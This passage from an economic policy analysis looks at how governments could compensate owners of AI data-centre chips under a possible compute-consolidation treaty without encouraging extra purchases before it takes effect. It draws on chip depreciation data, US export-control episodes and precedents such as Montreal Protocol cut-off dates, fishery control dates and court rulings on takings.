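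For a treaty that buyers expect within about a year, the case with a supply elasticity of 0.2 therefore seems more realistic, and even 0.2 may be too high. Demand may also respond less to price than the example assumes, since SemiAnalysis calls it "relatively inelastic (for now)". With a demand elasticity of 0.3 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 4.8% and output by only 1%.

A supply elasticity of 2 is more plausible if the treaty is several years away, but manufacturers would also anticipate the treaty. A packaging plant takes years to pay for itself, and the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council limit chip production. Compensation for chip owners would not cover TSMC's loss on a plant it could no longer fill. TSMC would be wary of expanding to meet orders prompted by a treaty that might close the new plant, so supply could stay tight for longer than in an ordinary boom.

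### Compensation for an asset that loses value

The worked example assumes a fixed treaty date. But buyers do not know when a treaty might come, and the longer it takes, the less their chips will be worth.

Suppose a treaty arrives at a yearly rate h, so that an h of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance each year. The chip loses value at a rate d, and the owner discounts future money at a rate r. (In earlier formulas r was the relief share.) If the government pays the chip's full value at the time, the payment in year t is worth e<sup>−dt</sup> for each dollar the chip cost, and the owner values that at e<sup>−rt</sup> as much today. The chance that the treaty arrives in a short interval around t is he<sup>−ht</sup> multiplied by the length of the interval. Adding up these amounts over all future dates gives

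h / (h + d + r)

for each dollar spent. If h and r are both 0.1, the expected payment is worth 50 cents for land that keeps its value and 20 cents for chips with a d of 0.3. (Strictly, a continuous rate of 0.3 takes 26% off a chip's value over a year. A fall of 30% a year gives 18 cents.)

These figures apply to a forced sale, where the government takes the chip and pays for all of it. If the owner keeps the chip under monitoring and loses 60% of its value, as in the worked example, full compensation is worth 12 cents per dollar instead of 20.

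| Yearly rate at which a treaty arrives | Land that keeps its value | Asset losing value at a rate of 0.15 | Asset losing value at a rate of 0.3 | Asset losing value at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 cents | 4 cents | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 0.1 | 50 cents | 29 cents | 20 cents | 14 cents |
| 0.5 | 83 cents | 67 cents | 56 cents | 45 cents |

Obsolescence makes the most difference when a treaty is unlikely to come soon. When h is 0.01, a payment is worth nearly four times as much to a landowner as to the owner of a chip with a d of 0.3, but only one and a half times as much when h is 0.5. Theory based on land therefore overstates the effect of compensation on chip buying when nobody is negotiating, but is a better guide once negotiations are serious. If buyers raised their estimate of h from 0.01 to 0.5 during a year of talks, the value of expected compensation would rise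 from about 2 cents to 56 cents.

Some buyers may hardly consider what happens later. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed the initial outlay after a few quarters. A firm that expected to recover its money that quickly would buy the chips whether or not a government promised to compensate it three years later.

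### How fast chips lose value

Estimates of d differ widely, mainly because people measure different things. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a line to the prices of data-centre chips and finds that the cost of a given amount of computing at a standard precision falls by 30% a year, halving roughly every two years. An old chip would lose value at about that pace if buyers cared only about how much computing it could do. It would lose value faster if it also used more electricity than newer chips for the same work.

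Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100, which cost $10,000 when it came out in May 2018, sold for $60 by March 2026, an average fall of 48% a year. The 40-gigabyte version of the A100 fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900, an average of 27% a year. They also built a cluster from used V100s, paying $215 for each chip in May 2024. Less than two years later, the same chip cost $50 to $60.

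In both cases the price fell faster as the chip aged. But used prices for the first three or four years are missing, because the largest cloud companies were still using the chips and few came up for sale. Those years matter most for a chip bought shortly before a treaty.

Specialist dealers ask about $7,800 for a refurbished 40-gigabyte A100, four times the eBay price, according to *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026). At that price, the chip's value would have fallen by only 7% a year, but dealers may not sell at the asking price, and an owner selling the chip would not receive the dealer's margin. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* puts the H100 at nearly 80% of its original value after about four years, a fall of around 5% a year.

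The depreciation rates in company accounts fall in between. The large cloud companies generally write their chips off over five or six years. If a company writes off the same amount each year, a chip's book value after three years is 40% of its cost on a five-year schedule and 50% on a six-year one, equivalent to average falls of 26% and 21% a year. Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of some equipment from six years to five because the technology was improving faster. Meta lengthened its estimates, which added $2.6 billion to its profit for 2025, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

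The investor Michael Burry thinks chips become obsolete in two or three years. A partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates says the hardware can be worthless in as little as three, according to Tully (2026) in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*. Chips can physically last much longer. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that one research cluster had to replace under 1% of its chips a year. But Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip still working does not prove that the accounts are right. Book value spreads a chip's purchase price over time and does not track what a buyer would pay today.

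The table converts these figures into the value of expecting full payment, with h and r both at 0.1.

| Evidence | Average fall in value per year | Value of the expected payment per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| V100 on eBay, 2018–2026 | 48% | 12 cents |
| Price of new computing | 30% | 18 cents |
| A100 on eBay, 2020–2026 | 27% | 19 cents |
| Five-year accounting life, first three years | 26% | 20 cents |
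| Six-year accounting life, first three years | 21% | 23 cents |
| Refurbished A100 from dealers, 2020–2026 | 7% | 37 cents |
| H100, 2022–2026 | 5% | 39 cents |

Rents for older chips rose during 2026. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing at rates agreed two or three years earlier. By October, rents had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even six-year-old A100s cost more to rent than in January. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 and H200 rents were still rising in the last week of November.

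Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, but Nvidia's chief financial officer and SemiAnalysis described the same trend earlier in the year. A chip's sale price also depends on what the chip is expected to earn in later years, but a chip whose rent rises for a year has probably not lost 30% of its value in that year.

A d of 0.3 therefore seems reasonable for a treaty several years away, but for a treaty in the next year d may be close to zero. Over that short period, a chip would hold its value more like land than the long-run figures suggest. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a glut or a better new generation can make used prices collapse rather than fall gradually, and compares chips to used Teslas, which lost 25–30% of their value a year after the company cut its prices for new cars. The shortage that supports old chips' prices would probably end just as supply became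 more elastic, so faster depreciation could replace limited supply as the protection against overbuilding.

### A treaty with a known date

If a treaty is certain to take effect in T years, a payment of the chip's full value on that date is worth e<sup>−(d+r)T</sup> today per dollar spent on the chip. The table uses d = 0.3, r = 0.1 and a $30,000 chip that loses 60% of its remaining value when monitoring begins.

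| Time from purchase to treaty | Value at purchase of full compensation | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2,400 | 8% |
| 3 years | $5,400 | 18% |
| 1 year | $12,100 | 40% |
| 3 months | $16,300 | 54% |
| 1 month | $17,400 | 58% |

Without compensation, a firm would bear these losses itself, so in the last few months before the treaty it would buy only chips it wanted for permitted work. Full compensation removes that reason to hold back, so the gap between what firms buy with and without compensation is widest just before the treaty. If the treaty date is uncertain, the same gap is spread over many years, because buyers cannot tell which months are the last.

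Buying a chip only for the compensation would not be profitable, even if the government were certain to pay full market value. A firm that bought a chip for $30,000 one month before the treaty would lose some of that money to depreciation and recover the rest. But if the date were known in advance, buyers could exploit small errors in the payment. Suppose the government paid 10% more than the chip was worth at the time. Someone who had bought it five years earlier would gain about 1% of the price in today's money, while someone who had bought it a month earlier would gain nearly 10% within weeks and so have a strong incentive to buy as many chips as possible.

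Manufacturers could do little to meet this late demand because equipment can take up to eight months to arrive, so buyers would mostly bid up the price of chips that already existed or were in production. If the government then based its payments on recent market prices, buyers would mind the higher price less because they would expect to get it back. The government's bill could rise a great deal even though the number of chips hardly changed. This is an inference from the model and has not yet been tested in chip markets.

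### Chips ordered before US export controls

Chinese companies have twice placed very large orders for a chip they expected the United States to restrict. In October 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best data-centre chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with connections between chips slow enough to comply with the rules.

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800s for delivery that year, for $1 billion, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. The companies were worried that the United States would tighten its export rules, and on 17 October it extended them to the A800. The new rules were due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately. The Wall Street Journal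 reported that Nvidia had already delivered the 2023 orders but might have to cancel about $5 billion of orders for 2024.

Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In April 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. In its previous financial year, Nvidia's revenue from all products in China was about $17 billion. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

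According to Nvidia's accounts, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences after all.

Fear of new controls does not explain all of these orders. Chinese companies were expanding their AI services in both years, and after the developer DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025, many firms wanted chips to run it. The order figures come from press reports that cite unnamed sources, and there is no estimate of what the companies would have bought if they had expected the rules to stay the same.

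These buyers also expected scarcity, and they had no prospect of compensation from the United States. They wanted chips they could keep using after it became illegal to buy more, much as American hauliers bought trucks before the 2007 engine standards. The chips still appealed to buyers in September 2026, when SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported that A800 prices in China had just risen again. The closest parallel in a consolidation treaty would be an exemption for existing chips, because an owner who expected monitoring and full compensation could not expect a similar gain.

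The orders show that large chip buyers can act quickly on an expected rule, but this helps them little if the chips are not ready. H20 sales in the quarter when the controls arrived came to less than a third of the reported orders, and most of the money committed in 2023 was for chips due after the rules changed. The Chinese companies were competing with buyers elsewhere who had no reason to hurry. Before a consolidation treaty with compensation, cloud companies in nearly every country might try to buy early at once, so each would probably find it harder to get extra chips than the Chinese companies did.

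## Compensation rules that do not reward late purchases

A government can compensate chip owners without encouraging them to buy more if buying another chip does not increase the payment. Several kinds of rule are meant to do this. Most come from fisheries, land and energy, where they have had mixed success, and each would need different records of who owned which chips and when.

### Cut-off dates

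A cut-off date limits compensation to what people owned on a certain day. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps factories in developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has used such dates since 1995. That year, its executive committee decided not to pay to convert any capacity installed after 25 July. The committee met on 26–28 July, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), so the date had already passed and factory owners could not rush to install more capacity before it.

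The fund's refusal to pay for new capacity did not last. Many factories built after 1995 used HCFCs, which the treaty then allowed as a milder substitute for older chemicals. When the treaty's members decided in September 2007 to phase out HCFCs faster, they also told the committee to change its rules on post-1995 factories (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I*). A group was still negotiating the new cut-off in 2008 (UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, 2008), so an owner who built that year had to guess whether the factory would qualify. In April 2010 the committee chose 21 September 2007, the last day of the meeting that had agreed the faster phase-out (UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, 2010, gives the full criteria). An owner who had built in 2000 could now qualify.

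When governments agreed in October 2016 to phase down HFCs, the next group of refrigerants, they set the cut-off date several years ahead. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives the date as 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for the others. Owners therefore had more than three years, and in some countries more than seven, to install equipment that the fund would later help to replace. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them installed more because of this.

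American fishery councils use a weaker version called a control date. When a council starts considering limits on access to a fishery, it publishes a notice that anyone who enters after a certain date may get no credit for it later. The notice is meant to discourage people from buying boats just to qualify while the council works out the rules. But it does not bind the council, which can choose another date or abandon the plan.

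Working out the rules can take so long that the control date becomes outdated. The Pacific council set a control date of 6 November 2003 for trawlers that catch groundfish, but the quotas did not begin until 2011. Fishing businesses got credit only for their catches from 1994 to 2003. Some that had invested after 2003 sued, and a district judge ordered the government to reconsider. The government did, and kept the same years. In *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016), an appeals court upheld the decision, partly because moving the date would have rewarded the speculation that the date was meant to prevent.

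If a government announces a future cut-off date for compensating chip purchases, buyers will hurry to meet it. Kaplow notes that any delay before a reform can have this effect if late investments still qualify for the old treatment. Even without a rush, the delay is expensive. The four largest cloud firms may be paying Nvidia about $290 billion a year, which at $30,000 a chip buys about 2.4 million chips every 90 days. If each chip would lose $12,000 under a treaty, as the example chip would, 90 days' notice would add $29 billion to the cost of full compensation.

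A cutoff date in the past avoids rewarding late purchases but looks retroactive. It breaks no government promise, though a firm that bought chips in the excluded period can fairly object that it had no warning. Moving the date back by one month excludes about 800,000 more chips and saves $9.7 billion. Setting it to the day before the announcement would be unfair to almost no one, but firms that heard about the talks early could still buy chips before the cutoff. This is a real possibility under the MIRI draft, which expects confidential disclosures before the treaty is public.

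A cut-off date in the past also requires reliable records. Data-centre chips have serial numbers, and manufacturers know when they shipped them, so a government could probably date most purchases by large cloud firms. Chips that passed through several resellers would be harder to date, and smuggled chips harder still. The MIRI draft calls for early tracking of large clusters, which would help if it began before the cut-off.

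Some foam makers used HCFCs only in ready-mixed imports that had never appeared in official statistics. To get help for them from the Multilateral Fund, a country had to list the firms that had existed before the 2007 cut-off and say how much each had used. UNEP reports that the fund would pay nothing for quantities the country left out. Chip owners could similarly have to declare within two months what they held on the cut-off date, or lose their claim. That would encourage them to declare their chips, but also to claim chips they bought after that date.

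Chips on order complicate this further, because firms often commit to them long before delivery. When Congress repealed a tax credit for new equipment in 1986, it applied the repeal to equipment put into service from the start of that year but exempted buyers who already had a binding contract. If a government counted signed contracts for chips, firms that expected a treaty could sign large contracts that were cheap to cancel. It would be safer to count only money the buyer had already paid and could not get back.

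### Excluding value that the treaty creates

American courts limit how much an owner can gain from expecting the government to buy. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government had taken land in California to reroute a railway line that a new dam would flood. Land prices in the area had risen after Congress authorised the dam in 1937. The Supreme Court held that owners could not claim the increase caused by the project if their land was probably within its scope from the time the government committed itself. Owners of nearby land that the government decided to take only later could claim the increase.

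The Court reasoned similarly about movable property in *United States v. Cors* (1949). The government had requisitioned a tugboat during the Second World War, when its own need for tugs had raised their price, and the Court held that the government did not have to pay for that increase.

For chips, the *Miller* rule would matter most just before a treaty, when buyers who expected compensation might bid up the price of a limited supply. In the earlier example with tight supply, this raised the price from $30,000 to $32,000. The government would exclude the $2,000 increase when valuing the chip, so a late buyer would bear it. However, the rule changes only the payment for each chip. A firm that bought 1,000 extra chips would still get 1,000 extra payments, so the government would still need a cut-off date.

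The government would also have to estimate what prices would have been without the treaty. It could record the price of each chip model before negotiations began and then adjust for normal depreciation. But chip rents rose sharply in 2026 for reasons unrelated to any treaty, and owners would argue that a later rise was also unrelated. The same problem arises if fear of the treaty lowers prices. A 1970 federal law directs agencies that buy land to disregard increases and decreases in value that a project causes, and a treaty could apply that principle to chips.

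### What a buyer should have expected

Some courts have asked whether the owner could reasonably have expected the old law to last. Germany's Constitutional Court did so in its December 2016 ruling on the country's exit from nuclear power. A 2002 law had capped the electricity each reactor could still generate. In 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within months, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it reversed the extension and set a closing date for every reactor.

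The Court held that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired them. It also found that the government could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost output. But the government had to offer compensation for electricity that some companies could have generated under the 2002 law and now could not. It also had to offer compensation for money that companies, relying on the extension, had invested between 28 October 2010, when parliament approved it, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry suspended it.

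The ruling thus protects investments only if companies made them while the government was encouraging them to invest, so the protected period has a start date as well as a cut-off date. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.43 billion, of which only about €143 million was for investments made in those four and a half months. A chip owner could make a similar claim if a government had urged it to build and then abruptly reversed its policy, but it would need dated evidence of both the encouragement and its own spending.

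A Dutch court was stricter in November 2022. The energy companies RWE and Uniper had opened new coal-fired power stations in the Netherlands in the mid-2010s, and a 2019 law banned them from burning coal from 2030. The District Court of The Hague accepted that the ban interfered with their property but awarded them nothing. It found that when the companies decided to build, they could have foreseen that the state might act against the plants' carbon emissions. They also had ten years to adapt and could switch to other fuels. The government paid €52.5 million to the owner of an older plant that had to stop burning coal almost immediately.

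Buyers would have less to gain from buying late if they expected courts to reason like this. Suppose courts reduced compensation steadily, from the full amount for a buyer who could see no chance of a treaty when buying, to half at a 25% chance and nothing at 50% or above. For the example chip, the prospect of compensation would be worth $540 at a 5% chance, $1,500 at 25% and nothing at 50%. Guaranteed full compensation would be worth $600, $3,000 and $6,000 at the same chances. The test would therefore do little to discourage purchases while a treaty seemed remote, but a lot once negotiations became serious.

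Such a rule would be hard to apply, though. Kaplow considers paying only owners whose investments were sensible given the risk, but thinks it would be very difficult to determine which ones were. He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Jill Fisch to protect people who relied on law that had long been settled. He objects that law rarely changes suddenly. People have usually seen a reform coming for a while before it passes, so somebody has to decide when the old law stopped being settled.

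A government could argue that anyone who bought chips after November 2025 could have read the MIRI draft. That date seems too early, since a non-profit's proposal is very different from government policy. A formal announcement of negotiations would be a much clearer date. A vaguer test could also discourage companies from discussing the risk, because a warning to shareholders about a possible treaty would be good evidence that the company had foreseen it.

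### Payments that ignore an owner's own purchases

A fixed payment gives owners no reason to buy more chips, but it is hard to find an amount that is related to an owner's loss and does not depend on the owner's choices.

The Multilateral Fund has tried fixed sums for countries that use small amounts of refrigerant. In 2010 it offered $350,000 for the period up to 2020 to a country that used between 160 and 200 tonnes of HCFCs a year to service equipment, and $560,000 to one that used between 200 and 320 tonnes. A country got no extra money for using more within a band. But a country just below 200 tonnes could gain $210,000 by slightly raising its average over the two years that counted. There was still time to do this when the committee adopted the rule, because one of those years was 2010. A chip fund with bands would have the same problem at each boundary unless it counted only past holdings.

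For factories, the fund mostly used standard rates. UNEP lists $6.30 per kilogram of HCFC for the extra running costs of converting an air-conditioner factory, whatever the factory's actual costs. With a standard rate, owners have no reason to inflate their costs, and officials don't have to assess each factory. But a factory that uses more HCFC still gets more money, so a standard rate per chip would reward owners for each extra chip.

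Fixed payments can also reward late purchases if the government later updates the records they are based on. In 1996 the United States began paying many farmers according to their past plantings, so that planting more would not raise their payments. In 2002 Congress let farmers update their records using their plantings from 1998 to 2001. Those who had expanded could then receive more, and farmers had reason to expect that later plantings might count too.

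A government could also pay each owner according to what similar owners hold. Since 1983 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, has similarly paid hospitals a set price for each type of case, based mainly on average costs across hospitals. Suppose a government paid each of the four largest cloud firms $12,000 for every chip in the group's average holdings. If one firm bought an extra chip, the average would rise by a quarter of a chip and the firm's own payment by $3,000. At a 20% chance of a treaty, this is worth $600, still more than the example chip's $400 shortfall. If the government instead used the average of the other three firms, the extra chip would not raise its buyer's payment.

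This could be very unfair to firms that are unlike the others. If three firms held a million chips each and the fourth held 200,000, the fourth would receive $12 billion for a loss of $2.4 billion. There are more small owners, and they may be easier to compare, but a government would need good data on all of them to put universities in one group and small cloud firms in another.

*Taking the Castle* (Shapiro 2002) bases compensation on a different comparison. Perry Shapiro, who helped develop the original land model, accepts that paying nothing is efficient but thinks no democracy would put up with it. In his model, a road raises the value of all the nearby land that it does not occupy. He would pay owners on the route what similar land off the route is worth once the road is built. Their payment does not depend on what they built, so they stop building on land that the road will cover, and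 they end up as well off as their neighbours off the route. The government could issue an IOU and set the amount later. Unlike the *Miller* rule, this gives owners a share of the value that the project creates.

The proposal does not transfer well to chips. Land on the route can be compared with neighbouring land that isn't taken, but a consolidation treaty would cover nearly every large cluster. The closest comparison would be a chip that the treaty exempted, which was worth $28,000 in the earlier example because of its scarcity. Compensating the owner of a monitored chip up to that value would cost $20,000 instead of $12,000 and would leave the owner better off with a treaty than without one. Shapiro's model also assumes a fixed amount of land, so an owner can build a bigger house but can't add another plot. A chip buyer can always buy another chip and claim compensation for it.

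### Payments that fall over time

A government could reduce the payment as a chip gets older, so that it does not refund ordinary depreciation. On its own, this favours late purchases. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and a treaty removes 60% of what remains, the owner of a new $30,000 chip loses $18,000 and the owner of a three-year-old one loses about $6,200. Compensating both in full would pay more for the new chip, so the government also needs a cut-off date to exclude recent purchases.

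The payment could also fall over time. Under a 2020 law, Germany held auctions in which owners of coal-fired power stations bid for payments to close. The maximum payment fell from €165,000 per megawatt in the first auction to €89,000 in the last, and the government could later order the remaining plants to close without payment. Competition between owners brought the average payment in the first auction down to about €66,000 per megawatt. The law also stopped companies from opening new coal plants unless they had a permit by 29 January 2020.

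A similar schedule for chips would encourage owners to hand over or declare their chips early, which could help inspectors a great deal. It would do less to prevent buying before the treaty, since a firm could buy chips and surrender them in the first round. Germany avoided that problem mainly through its permit date. Age and calendar schedules both need fairly simple records. An age schedule needs each chip's model and delivery date, and a calendar schedule needs the date the owner declared the chip.

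### Levies on purchases

A levy on each new chip can cancel the incentive to overbuild if it equals the payment buyers expect, as in the earlier example. The United States funds compensation for vaccine injuries in roughly this way, by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, gets its money mainly from developed countries, in shares that follow the United Nations' scale of contributions, according to the US government report *International Environment*. A factory owner in a developing country therefore pays almost nothing towards the fund, however much equipment they install. If states financed a chip fund this way, buyers would still have the full incentive to overbuild.

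A levy works badly if it lags behind the risk. Suppose the chance of a treaty jumps from 20% to 50% and the government needs a month to raise the levy. During that month, a buyer can get cover worth $6,000 for $2,400, a discount of $3,600. Announcing the increase in advance would cause the same rush as announcing a cut-off. The government could suspend new cover whenever the risk changed sharply, but chips bought during the suspension would then get no compensation, just as if a cut-off date had passed.

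Some fisheries collect the levy after the buyout. In 2003 the US government spent about $46 million buying out 91 trawlers in the same Pacific groundfish fishery that had just received a control date. About $36 million of this was a loan, which the remaining fishermen repay through a fee of up to 5% on their landings. The fee works because those who stay gain from having fewer competitors. A treaty that affected every large cluster would leave fewer owners who had gained and could be charged. The best owners to charge might be those who already ran only permitted work and so lost little, though they would object to paying for others' losses.

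A levy would at least create good records, because each receipt would show when an owner bought a chip. If the fund covered only chips with a receipt, owners would have to declare their purchases when they made them rather than reconstruct them years later.

### Charges on unusually large stocks

A government can go further and charge people who stocked up. Before ten countries joined the European Union on 1 May 2004, traders in some of them could profit by importing many farm products cheaply and selling them at higher EU prices after the country joined. The EU required the new members to charge owners of surplus stocks. The charge was generally the difference between the EU's import duty and the country's old one. To decide what counted as surplus, officials considered average stocks in earlier years and how the owner had built up the current ones.

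Estonia compared each firm's stock on the day the country joined the EU with the firm's average over the previous four years, multiplied by 1.2 to allow for growth in farming. Separate rules for sugar made the country itself responsible. The European Commission found a surplus of 91,464 tonnes in Estonia, nearly 70 kilograms per inhabitant, and the charge came to about €46 million. Estonia argued that many families had stored sugar at home, where jam-making was a tradition, but it lost in court in 2009.

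If a government applied the Estonian formula to chips, it would find a surplus at almost every owner. Suppose a firm held 100,000 chips four years ago and has doubled its stock every year since, to 1.6 million. Its average over the four earlier years is 375,000, so the formula would allow 450,000 and treat the other 1.15 million as surplus, even though the firm had kept to its usual rate of growth. The government could compare the stock with the firm's earlier trend instead, but new companies have no trend, and established ones would produce expansion plans to justify almost any purchase. The government would also need several years of reliable holdings data for each owner.

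Charging owners when the treaty begins also gives them a reason to hide their chips. Refusing to compensate them for late purchases seems safer, because they lose nothing by declaring chips that don't qualify.

### A worked rule for chips

The following rule combines several of these ideas. When governments announce formal negotiations, they also announce that compensation will cover only chips held the day before. Owners have 60 days to declare these chips, with serial numbers and proof of delivery. If a treaty follows, the government pays half the average loss for each model of chip. The claim stays with the chip, so it passes to the buyer if the chip is sold and does not extend to a replacement bought later.

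The example chip would lose $12,000 under a treaty, so the payment is $6,000. For a chip on order at the cut-off, the payment is proportional to the money the buyer had already paid and could not recover, so a buyer who had paid 30% of the price would get $1,800. If negotiations took two years longer than expected and chips lost 30% of their value each year, the payment for a delivered chip would fall from $6,000 to about $2,900.

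| When the buyer acquired the chip | Payment under a treaty | Expected value at a 20% chance | Expected value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered before the cut-off | $6,000 | $30,800 | $29,000 |
| On order at the cut-off, 30% paid | $1,800 | $29,960 | $26,900 |
| Ordered after the cut-off | $0 | $29,600 | $26,000 |

If extra chips do no harm, the values in the last row are the efficient ones, so a firm that turns the chip down after the cut-off decides correctly. The government would still have to pay the monitored value of any late chips it took instead of monitoring. Any danger that extra chips create for other people would need a separate charge, because the rule does not cover it.

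Firms could still buy early in the hope of being covered. A buyer who sees a 20% chance of a treaty would buy the example chip if they thought a treaty had more than a one-in-three chance of bringing this payment. With full compensation, that threshold would fall to one in six, which is one reason to pay only half. The surprise also works best the first time, as with quotas based on past catches.

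Firms that bought chips after the cut-off date would lobby to move it. A firm with 100,000 such chips would gain $600 million if the government agreed to include them, and it could point out that the Multilateral Fund once moved its own cut-off date by 12 years. Writing the cut-off date into the first joint announcement would make it harder for one government to change it alone.

Some owners would also be tempted to pass off late purchases as early ones. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $54,000 per chip if inspectors caught only one false claim in ten, but only $6,000 if they caught half. Manufacturers' shipping records, which would help inspectors catch false claims, could therefore deter cheating more effectively than very harsh penalties.

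A government might want to pay universities and small firms more than half, because they have fewer people to share the loss. Larger companies would then have a reason to split their holdings among small subsidiaries. According to UNEP, the Multilateral Fund pays small factories up to 40% more per kilogram than large ones, but guards against such splitting by counting everything an enterprise uses and excluding factories that a multinational corporation partly or wholly owns. A chip scheme could similarly count all the chips under common ownership.

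The rule would not stop companies from rushing to finish large training runs, since it covers only hardware. It also would not keep every chip in the country. In the earlier example, an owner had to be paid $7,000 not to move the chip abroad, so a $6,000 payment would be $1,000 too little. Even if the government raised the payment, owners would get nothing for chips bought after the cut-off, and the government would have to keep those chips in the country through export controls or by persuading more countries to join the treaty.
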